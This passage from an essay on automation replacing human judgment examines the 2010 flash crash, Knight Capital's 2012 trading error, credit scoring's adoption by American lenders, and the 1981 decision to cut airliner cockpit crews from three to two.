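To deal with future crashes, the Commission recommended circuit breakers, automatic price limits and trading halts across the linked markets. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1988) called its proposals "notably mild" and regretted that Wall Street had not supported them more strongly. In October 1988 the exchanges introduced halts of one hour after a 250-point fall in the Dow and two hours after a 400-point fall. By October 1997, when a falling market first triggered such halts, the exchanges had changed them to 30 minutes after a 350-point fall and one hour after a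 550-point fall. A halt gives people time to find buyers and arrange credit, but it does not restrict automated strategies on days when the market does not fall far enough to trigger one.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 the most heavily traded American stock-index product was the E-mini, an S&P 500 future that trades only electronically. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and hold only small positions, did about a third of the trading in it.

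The CFTC and SEC staff report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traced the crash to one large order. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its stocks. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed the seller was Waddell & Reed. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

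WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the trader could have managed the order personally or given it to a broker. In an earlier sale of at least that size, the firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the order went through in about 20 minutes.

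High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. With few other buyers, they also traded the same contracts back and forth with each other, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect in a passage that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted. This trading counted as volume, so for every 1,000 contracts they passed around, the algorithm was set to sell another 90.

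By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place until an auction set a new price. The E-mini then steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

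Some individual stocks and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' orders. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined what high-frequency traders had done, using confidential records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade. They picked out the accounts that traded actively but kept their positions small relative to their volume, both during the day and at its end. They classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers. The 16 accounts, out of more than 15,000, did 34% of the trading in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash.

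The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed the sale, because their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts and the fund was selling 75,000. They also hardly changed their behaviour as prices fell. On the three earlier days, they bought an average of 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (the smallest possible step) than in a second when it did not move. The slower market makers instead bought as prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders responded differently during the 13-minute fall, and all but one of the differences were statistically insignificant.

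In a 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". These traders took the last few orders at each price before slower traders could reach them, which moved the price sooner. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* emphasizes that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash.

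That finding is only partly reassuring. A habit of selling just ahead of slower traders costs them little on a calm day, but can make things worse when everyone wants to sell. The data do count against the popular story that computerised traders panicked and stopped trading, at least in the E-mini. Total volume had doubled, so the 16 accounts traded about three-quarters more contracts than on an average day earlier that week. (Firms trading individual stocks may have behaved differently.)

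Other researchers probably can't check these results, because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after the first version of the paper appeared. The sell order is also disputed. The data vendor Nanex argues that the fund never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders were of that kind. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly blamed a badly timed trade with a "fire-and-forget algorithm" rather than a systemic fault.

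In a survey that June, more than 80% of American advisers to retail investors thought that overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading was a main cause of the day's swings. Some critics wanted to ban high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues preferred short trading pauses. They argued that firms would pass the cost of taxes or fees on to other investors, and that the least sophisticated would pay the most.

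Regulators also chose pauses. In June 2010 they began a trial that halted a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A system called limit up–limit down replaced the trial from 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, normally 5% either side for the largest companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A trade 60% away from the recent price is therefore no longer possible in normal trading hours. Firms can still automate as much as they like within the band, and nobody has to approve their orders. Such limits make automated trading easier for everyone else to accept.

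### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed stocks. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003, nine years before the accident, but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

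In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven good servers, which set off Power Peg there too. By the time they stopped it, Knight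 had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute of the error.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the open, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already and spot any breach themselves.

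Competition does not explain this well. Having a second technician check the work would have cost almost nothing, and Knight bore most of the loss, so any firm that had compared the two costs would have paid for the check. Knight never compared them, because its review of its controls did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, one of its trading desks had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

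The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued it within days with $400 million. In July 2013 Knight merged with GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm, to form KCG Holdings. Virtu Financial, another high-frequency trading firm, bought KCG in 2017.

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders, and orders above preset financial limits, before they reach the market. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply, and Knight's had signed a certificate in March 2012. Knight settled for $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the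 rule (SEC, 2013). That was less than 3% of what the error had already cost Knight, so the accident itself was probably a much stronger warning to other brokers than the penalty.

Later rules extended the same approach. The SEC's Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading venues to test their systems, prepare for failures and report serious ones, though it doesn't generally cover brokers such as Knight. The European Union's rules, in force since 2018, require firms that trade by algorithm to test their software, set limits before orders go out and keep a "kill" function that can cancel all their orders at once. The EU rules also require staff to monitor trading in real time, which is the closest any of these rules come to requiring human control, but the staff are there to stop the system and don't have to approve what it does.

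None of these rules caps the amount of automated trading. They make it more expensive, especially for small firms, but every competitor in the same market has to pay the added cost. In return, brokers and investors get some protection from one another's mistakes.

### High-frequency trading's share after 2009

Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market depend heavily on who makes them. The consultancy TABB Group produced many of the early estimates for American stocks. *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009) reported TABB's figure of as much as 73% of daily volume, up from 30% in 2005. TABB soon changed the 73% to 70% and admitted to "definitional ambiguities", according to Global Custodian's *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading*. By October it was using 61%. These three figures for a single year span 12 percentage points, more than the later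 fall in high-frequency trading's share, which WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* put at ten points.

The later figures in the table come from WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* and Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined*. The last figure also includes non-bank market makers, so a narrower count would probably be lower.

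| Period | Share of volume | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 61% | US stocks, TABB's estimate |
| 3–5 May 2010 | 34% | E-mini futures, the 16 busiest accounts of their type |
| 6 May 2010 | 29% | The same 16 accounts |
| About 2012 | 51% | US stocks, TABB's estimate |
| Some years after 2012 | Just over 50% | US stocks, definition unclear |
| 2025 | Close to 45% | US stocks, high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers |

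High-frequency trading's share of American stock trading fell by about ten percentage points between 2009 and 2012, a period that includes the flash crash. The share changed little in the years after Knight's accident.

Investors had few ways to avoid high-frequency traders, which makes it less likely that caution caused the fall. Traders can't see who is on the other side of a trade in E-minis or on the stock exchanges, so a fund could not refuse to deal with a high-frequency firm as Kemper had refused to deal with Bear Stearns. It could only send its orders to a different venue.

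Investors also disagreed about whether high-frequency trading was harmful. TABB's research director, Sussman (2009), told the Senate that 83% of the institutional investors his firm had spoken to thought it had a positive or neutral effect. But more than half the traders in Opalesque's *TradeTech survey of traders* (2009) thought it affected volatility and costs, and 41% wanted more regulation. In a Liquidnet survey, more than two-thirds of traders at asset managers were concerned about it, according to WatersTechnology's *Institutional Traders Concerned By High-Frequency Trading*. Liquidnet had an interest in the result because it runs a venue where institutions trade large blocks with one another.

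Lower profits explain the fall better. The brokerage Rosenblatt Securities estimated that high-speed firms' profits from American stocks dropped by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2012. These firms tend to earn most when prices swing and volume is heavy, as in the financial crisis. By 2012 markets were calmer and many more firms were competing for the same trades. The 2025 figure also fits this explanation, since Markets Media attributes part of it to volatile prices and thin markets.

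Caution may still have played an indirect part. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2010 that some people blamed the flash crash for a slowdown in the markets since May. If frightened investors traded less, high-frequency firms had fewer customers to profit from. That would explain a fall in the number of stocks these firms traded, but it less easily explains a fall in their share of total trading.

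Merrill Lynch cited small investors' worries when it gave up index arbitrage for clients. Brokers now send many of these investors' orders to wholesalers, automated firms that fill them away from the exchanges, as Knight did. Wholesalers' share of American stock volume rose from 27% in January 2024 to 34% in June 2025, according to MEMX's *Retail Trading Insights*. In 2025, 27% of American stock volume involved a payment to the broker for sending the order, according to an analysis by the rating agency Moody's, reported by Investment Executive.

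## Credit scoring in place of loan officers' judgment

Unlike investors who wanted to avoid high-frequency traders, American lenders could refuse credit scoring, and for years most did. A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, using statistics on how earlier borrowers behaved. It replaced judgmental lending, in which a loan officer assessed each applicant. The lender both bought and used the scoring system, and it usually bore the loss when a borrower defaulted, so it had good reason to care how well the scores predicted repayment.

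### How a scorecard works

To build a scorecard, an analyst takes a lender's files on past borrowers and sorts them into good and bad loans. The lender has to decide what counts as bad, which might be one missed payment or three months of them. The analyst then looks for traits that differed between the two groups when the borrowers applied, and a statistical method gives each trait a weight. According to Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, analysts may find hundreds of traits with some predictive value, but usually only 8 to 12 end up on the card. Many of the others repeat the same information. (Fishelson-Holstine was a vice president of Fair Isaac, the firm that sold most of the scorecards.)

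One common method, logistic regression, finds the weights in

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

where p is the chance that the applicant repays, the x's are the applicant's traits and the b's are their weights. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so adding a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds by the same amount.

On a hypothetical scorecard, 80 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and every 20 points doubles the odds. Homeowners get 30 points and renters 15. More than five years in the same job adds 30 points, and a shorter time adds 10. Having repaid an earlier loan adds 40. A homeowner who has been two years in a job and has repaid a loan scores 80. A renter with the same record scores 65, which means odds of about 6 to 1, but would score 85 with more than five years in the job. A strength can therefore make up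 for a weakness, whereas under the rules many loan officers followed, failing any one test meant rejection.

The lender then has to choose a cut-off. If a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $1,000, lending pays only when

$$100p > 1000(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > 10$$

The cut-off on this scorecard is therefore 80 points. Seven loans at repayment odds of 6 to 1 would earn $600 from the six borrowers who repay and lose $1,000 on the seventh. Most of the people just below the cut-off would have repaid, but the lender can't tell which ones.

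Scoring also saves the cost of reviewing applications by hand. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications and its officers accept 600, of which 30 turn out bad. The loans earn $27,000. If each application costs $15 to review, the lender keeps $12,000. With a score that costs $1 per application and is only as accurate as the officers, it would keep $26,000. Cutting bad loans by a fifth while accepting the same number of people would add another $6,600.

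If the loans were ten times larger, with gains and losses in proportion, choosing borrowers better would be worth $66,000, while the saving on review would still be $14,000. A lender with many small loans can therefore profit from a mediocre scorecard, but one with a few large loans needs a scorecard that predicts at least about as well as its officers.

### Why lenders held out

American department stores and mail-order firms had employed credit managers since around the end of the nineteenth century. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how these managers met applicants, asked about their affairs and watched how they dressed and behaved. Josh Lauer, who wrote a book on the history of creditworthiness, says in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that part of the job was judging whether a person seemed organised, mature and responsible.

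In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, published a statistical comparison of good and bad instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies. He found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income, and that women were better risks than men. Other academics were interested, but lenders mostly ignored the work. Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, notes that such calculations were slow before computers and that most bankers found them hard to follow. Kiviat, drawing on Lauer, adds that credit managers did not want to give up the idea that good lending depended on judging character. They also wanted to protect their own position, since scoring would make their expertise less valuable.

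William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. Both worked in operations research, the use of mathematics to solve practical problems in organisations. In 1958 they sent a proposal for credit scoring to 50 of the largest lenders. Only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. Fair, Isaac built scorecards for it and by 1960 had a system for all of its roughly 800 offices.

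For *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, Poon (2007) interviewed former employees of Fair, Isaac about how the firm won over other lenders. The early scorecards were physical cards, designed for small-town clerks who had no calculators. A clerk looked up a number for each answer and added the numbers up. Each lender needed its own card, based on its own borrowers. To make one, analysts photographed paper files in storerooms, and housewives paid by the piece turned the handwriting into codes for a computer.

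A scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop, and some lenders recovered this by buying fewer credit reports, without making better loans. A report cost $2 or $3, and some applicants scored so well on the application form alone that the clerk didn't need to buy one. At those prices, a lender had to avoid buying about 11,000 to 16,000 reports to pay for the scorecard.

Large retailers such as Macy's and Bloomingdale's adopted credit scoring in the 1960s. They had already computerised their billing and stock records, and customers who wanted to buy on credit often wouldn't wait days, or even hours, for a decision. Banks were slower to adopt scoring. At congressional hearings in 1974, an industry representative objected that formal scoring would "freeze credit granting criteria into established molds." The witness argued that an applicant who satisfied a lender's formula might seem entitled to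 a loan, even though the money was the lender's own.

### From bank cards to mortgages

The hearings led to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Act, with its amendments, banned lenders from using race, sex, marital status and certain other traits in credit decisions. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act gave special recognition to scoring systems that were "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." A bank that used one was much safer from discrimination claims than a bank that relied on its officers' judgment, which bankers had defended in the hearings.

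Credit cards were spreading at the same time. In the early 1970s Bank of America took about a week to decide on a card application. Its staff read the form, ordered credit reports and sometimes telephoned employers, which was a lot of work for a small loan. Scoring made cards cheaper to issue, and the share of American households with a general-purpose card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998.

In 1979 Bill Fair told Congress that lenders used credit scoring in 20% to 30% of credit decisions. Fishelson-Holstine reports that 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies used it by the end of the 1970s. The figures are compatible because hers include any lender that scored at least one type of credit.

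In 1989 Fair, Isaac released a general-purpose score, soon known as the FICO score. It was based on the files of credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and payments from many lenders. A lender could now score people it had never dealt with and no longer needed a custom scorecard. The bureaus were reluctant to sell the score, so Fair, Isaac persuaded large lenders to ask them for it. When one bureau, TRW, tried to back out of negotiations, lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere, according to Poon. By 1991 all three national bureaus offered a version.

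Mortgage lenders were the last to adopt credit scores. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a federally chartered company that buys mortgages from lenders, wrote to them endorsing FICO scores and treating 660 as the line between prime and subprime loans. Fannie Mae, its larger counterpart, also recommended the scores. Kiviat reports that Freddie Mac's decision surprised even Fair, Isaac, which produced the scores. By 2004 Fair, Isaac estimated that its score was used in more than three-quarters of new American mortgages.

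### The evidence on accuracy and profit

Fair, Isaac sold scoring mainly as a better way to predict who would repay. Fishelson-Holstine claims that a typical lender could cut its losses by 20% to 30% while accepting the same share of applicants, or accept 20% to 30% more applicants with the same losses. But Rona-Tas found that the argument over scoring had been settled on surprisingly little direct evidence, most of it from Fair, Isaac. Chandler and Coffman, whose 1979 article was often cited in favour of scoring, admitted that nobody had reported a study comparing scoring with judgment.

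Psychologists had more evidence, though little of it concerned money. A review published in 2000 covered 136 comparisons of human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in up to half of them, and people did better in at most one in seven. Only five of the comparisons concerned economic subjects. The mechanical method did better in four of these, but only marginally in two of them.

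Lenders had trouble producing better evidence because they never learned whether the people they rejected would have repaid. A bank could find out by lending to every applicant for a while, but this would be expensive, and news of it would attract a different sort of applicant. In the Federal Reserve's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), the fair-lending consultant Calvin Bradford raised another problem. One of Fair, Isaac's comparisons used lenders who already wanted to replace their judgmental systems, so their loan officers may have been worse than average.

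*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) provides more detailed evidence from a company that sold used cars on credit, mostly to people with low incomes and poor credit records. More than half of its loans ended in default. Before June 2001, its dealers assessed applicants informally and required every buyer to put down at least $600. Afterwards, the company scored applicants with its own formula, raised the minimum down payment for the riskiest to as much as $1,500, and offered the safest ones larger loans. The paper compares loans made in 2000 with those made from July 2001 to June 2002.

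Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of about $9,000. Among high-risk applicants, the share who bought a car fell by more than half, and the default rate among buyers fell from 70% to 62%. Profit per high-risk loan rose by $1,205. Low-risk applicants were about as likely to buy as before, and their default rate hardly changed, but they bought better cars with bigger loans. The cars cost the company $431 more on average, and it charged $1,125 more for them. Profit per low-risk loan rose by $1,059.

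The gain per high-risk loan overstates the benefit, because the company made far fewer of these loans. Profit per high-risk applicant fell slightly, or rose by $105 after including the $1,000 that the company estimated it cost to sell and administer each loan. Profit per low-risk applicant rose by $595.

The study has no comparison group of lenders that continued without scores, so a general change in the market could have produced some of the gain. But unemployment was higher in the second period, which should have made loans less profitable. A bigger problem is that the company hadn't used credit bureau records at all before 2001. It adopted new information and a new way of using it at the same time, so the $1,000 doesn't measure how much better a formula is than an officer who reads the same file. It does give an idea of what the company lost by waiting until 2001 to adopt a method that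 finance companies had used since 1958.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications to a human underwriter or an algorithm. Loans from the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. An earlier version (Jansen and colleagues, 2020) gives the sample as 140,000 applications. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones, the opposite of what defenders of human judgment had always said about unusual cases. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more scope to put their own interests before the lender's, so poor incentives probably explain some of it.

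These results come from fairly ordinary times, and a formula based on past borrowers depends on new ones behaving similarly. The advantage seems to have reversed when COVID-19 struck. In a comparison of loans just above and just below the FICO scores at which lenders switch between human and automated underwriting, automated decisions did better before the pandemic and human ones did better after it began.

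For mortgages, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae ran their own tests in the 1990s and concluded that their models predicted default better than human underwriters, as long as the information about the borrower was accurate. That information became less reliable as lenders stopped collecting documents the software didn't need, which made fraud easier. In the early 2000s Wall Street firms pooled mortgages and sold shares in them to investors, who took credit scores as evidence that the loans were sound. The scores failed to predict how many of the loans would go bad. A lender that had sold its mortgages bore only a small share of the loss, so it had less reason than a car dealer or a department store to check how well the scores worked.

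### What overcame the resistance

The department stores adopted scoring before the 1974 Act and before anyone had published good evidence of its accuracy, so cost and speed were probably their main reasons. A custom scorecard was a large investment, but each further application then cost very little to process. According to Fishelson-Holstine, scoring later cut the time needed to assess a small-business loan application from 8–12 hours to 30 minutes.

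The Act and the boom in credit cards came too close together to separate their effects on banks. Banks had resisted scoring to defend their freedom to choose borrowers, and cheaper processing could not answer that objection. The legal protection that scoring offered did, because that freedom now exposed banks to lawsuits. But the law alone probably would not have persuaded banks to pay for scoring if they hadn't also needed to process many small loans. Scoring also appealed to bank managers, according to Rona-Tas, because it gave them tighter control over lending and let them replace skilled officers with cheaper staff.

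Pressure from other firms mattered more later. Visa, MasterCard and American Express came to expect their partner lenders to use scoring. Mortgage lenders adopted it quickly once Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which bought many of their loans, recommended it. Rona-Tas doubts that scoring improved mortgage lending much, because a bank can sell the house if the borrower defaults, and its main risk is a fall in house prices. If that is right, many mortgage lenders probably adopted scores to keep their loans easy to sell.

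Lenders had a better chance to learn from their decisions than the brokerages that went back to index arbitrage. A lender that started scoring could see within a year or two whether its defaults had gone up, and it bore the losses from any mistake. Department stores and banks may have adopted scoring because it was cheap, which on its own would be erosion, but they kept it after seeing the results on their own loans. Mortgage lenders that sold their loans got much weaker feedback.

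Once rivals used scoring, a bank also stood to lose more money by relying on loan officers' judgment. A bank that took a week to approve a card had to compete with banks that took minutes. It could also end up with more bad risks, because people the scoring banks had turned down would apply to it instead.

### Fairness and explanation

Lenders discriminated before they used statistics, and some early point systems made the discrimination explicit. In one example from the early 1970s, white applicants got 7 points, Hispanic applicants 4 and black applicants none. The law ended that but still let lenders use information correlated with race, such as postal codes. In 2007, 52% of black Americans and 30% of Hispanic Americans had credit scores in the lowest fifth, compared with 16% of white Americans.

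Bradford illustrated the effect of a cut-off with a deliberately extreme example. Of 100,000 applicants, 30,000 score below the cut-off of 620, including all 3,000 who will default. All 10,000 minority applicants are below the cut-off, but only 20,000 of the 90,000 white applicants are. If one in ten defaults in each group below the cut-off, the lender turns away 9,000 minority applicants and 18,000 white applicants who would have repaid, or 90% of all minority applicants but only 20% of all white applicants. Bradford said that real cut-offs in prime lending also rejected mostly people who would have repaid.

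Peter McCorkell, general counsel of Fair, Isaac, replied in the same Federal Reserve series that a score is fair if it measures risk equally well for everyone. He argued that because income and employment are unequal in the United States, an accurate measure of risk can't produce equal rejection rates. His firm had found that low- and moderate-income borrowers were as risky as others with the same score, or slightly more so. It also estimated, from eight sets of loans, that lenders using scores could have accepted significantly more of these borrowers than the loan officers had, with no rise in defaults. Bradford objected that the firm had not said what kinds of loans these were or how it had defined the traits it compared.

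Better data wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because the two men meant different things by fairness. If two groups default at different rates, an accurate score with a single cut-off will usually reject more people from one of them. Bradford asked, more practically, how many good applicants a lender may turn away before the harm outweighs the business reason. He also asked whether regulators should disallow a system with a discriminatory effect unless more than half the people below its cut-off were likely to default. With the earlier figures of $100 and $1,000, a loan to someone with an even chance of default loses $450 on average, so a lender would have to charge far more under such a rule.

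Critics also complained that scores were hard to explain. A loan officer can tell applicants why they were refused and what to change, while a scorecard contains only correlations. Bradford described a man whose score was low because he had too many open lines of credit. He consolidated his debts, as credit counsellors often advise, and his score stayed low because he now had too few. The law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and Fair, Isaac's products supplied up to four with each score. These reasons identify the traits that lowered an applicant's score, but as Bradford's example shows, acting on them may not help.

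Ellen Roche of Freddie Mac replied to critics that the alternative to credit scoring was slower and more subjective. She had a point, given how credit managers used to judge people. Letting loan officers override the scores could also bring bias back in. The Justice Department alleged that this had happened at Deposit Guaranty bank, where officers had been free to depart from the scores, in a case it settled with the bank in 1999.

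### Where people still decide

Large business loans are harder to score than credit cards. Most scoring models assume that one borrower's default doesn't affect another's. This simplification is tolerable for thousands of cardholders, but not when a bank lends to both a bicycle manufacturer and a chain of bicycle shops, to use Rona-Tas's example. A bank also has fewer past large business loans to learn from. And a few days of a loan officer's time cost little compared with the possible loss.

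Consumer lenders also still use judgment. About 26 million Americans have no file at the major credit bureaus, and another 19 million have files too thin or too old to score. According to research that Kiviat cites, some banks and credit unions look for the reasons behind a middling or low score, and treat an applicant who is polite and punctual as a better risk than the score indicates. In the Federal Reserve's series, the American Bankers Association said that none of the bankers it had consulted relied on a score alone for mortgages.

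Some lenders use a formula to decide whether to accept a borrower but let local staff negotiate the loan's price. Researchers found that the staff's price adjustments at one car lender raised profits by about 11% on average, and estimated that a central pricing model could have raised them by up to another 20%.

Newer models use more complicated patterns than a scorecard can represent. VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus created in 2006 to compete with FICO, was using some machine learning in its 4.0 model by 2022. Lenders have also tried new kinds of data, such as college majors, phone use and whether people fill in forms in capital letters. These changes make rejections even harder to explain, because a lender still has to give a rejected applicant the main reasons, and a model with thousands of inputs may not have any that a person could understand.

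Khoei, who studies automated underwriting, finds that some lenders process a large share of applications automatically while others still rely mostly on people, despite the evidence that automation can raise profits.

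## The number of pilots in an airliner cockpit

Airlines can't test smaller cockpit crews as freely as a lender can test a scorecard on a few thousand small loans, because a single mistake may kill several hundred people. Even so, the industry has twice tried to remove one person from the cockpit. The first attempt, to go from three crew members to two, succeeded, and a presidential task force endorsed it in 1981. The second, to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise, has stalled in Europe, where the regulator has postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

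Airlines buy and operate the aircraft, while passengers buy only the journey. Regulators and pilots' unions hold vetoes, and most of the caution in both episodes came from them.

### From three crew members to two

The third person in the cockpit was usually a flight engineer. Pan American added one to its flying boats in 1935, and engineers came to handle repairs at remote stops, control engine power and watch fuel consumption. By 1947 most American airlines and manufacturers thought domestic flights no longer needed one, and the new DC-6 had a cockpit for two. But several four-engined airliners had crashed, and pilots and engineers asked for a third crew member. Eastern and TWA were the only airlines that agreed. Both had already committed to the Lockheed Constellation, which had an engineer's seat, so a general rule would have imposed the same cost on their competitors. In 1948 the Civil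 Aeronautics Board required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

This history comes from the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of crew workload. It approved the DC-9 for a two-person crew that year and the Boeing 737 two years later.

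After that the main obstacle was the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, which wanted three people in the 737's cockpit. In 1970 arbitrators gave United's pilots a third crew member for the length of their next contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. A year later an arbitrator let Aloha fly with two, because it operated in fair weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its crews to two, and didn't accept the change until 1979, after President Carter appointed a board to settle the dispute. By then United and Western were the only American airlines still flying the 737 with three.

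A third cockpit seat costs an airline several salaries per aircraft. If an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and each crew member flies 750, the airline has to employ four people to fill that seat. Wien Air Alaska thought the saving from eliminating it was worth a strike of about two years.

Automation took over much of the cockpit work. When McDonnell Douglas developed the DC-9-80 from an earlier DC-9, the FAA counted ten changes that reduced the pilots' workload. Nine eliminated a task. The tenth combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and other guidance systems into one digital system with two computers, either of which could run it alone. Boeing planned to go further in its 757 and 767, which would monitor their own systems and show the pilots the condition of those systems on screens.

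ALPA replied that the engineer's duties would largely pass to the two pilots, and that the new work would be more mental than physical. The standard way to measure workload was to list and time the crew's visible tasks, which Douglas conceded missed mental work.

### The 1981 task force

The pilots' union, ALPA, objected strongly when the FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later, President Reagan appointed a task force to examine crew size. Its members were a former head of the FAA, a senior NASA pilot and an air force general. In the 120 days they were given, they held ten days of hearings and rode in the cockpits of dozens of flights.

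The unions argued that a third crew member could help look out for other aircraft, take on work when the pilots were overloaded, and step in if one of them fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines said that automation had left a third person with so little to do that boredom and distraction might make the flight less safe.

McLucas and colleagues examined 230 accidents involving American scheduled passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named the crew's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

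| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two crew members | Three crew members |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which have little to do with crew size. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but they flew longer routes. Most accidents happen near airports, so the task force gave more weight to the rates per departure.

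Other data also conflicted on whether a third crew member made flights safer. In voluntary safety reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. When three-person crews noticed another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases. But three-person crews reported about 25 near-collisions per million departures, compared with 15 for two-person crews.

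The task force called some of the safety data contradictory and some inconclusive. It nevertheless judged two-person crews to be at least as safe as three-person crews, and concluded unanimously that safety did not justify a third crew member in the DC-9-80 or, as designed, in the 757, 767 and Airbus A310. Aircraft with two-person crews had by then made more than 19 million departures in over 14 years, enough to rule out a large difference in safety, though the data did not prove the risks equal.

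This was mostly learning by the tests in the first section. Airlines wanted the savings, but many operators had established the safety record before the task force endorsed the change. Even ALPA had conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. Familiarity also mattered, as pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two people were as safe, while those who already flew in pairs mostly did not.

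The task force concluded that two people could fly a large long-range aircraft, provided that the airline carried a relief crew on flights of more than about eight hours.

### The proposals for one pilot

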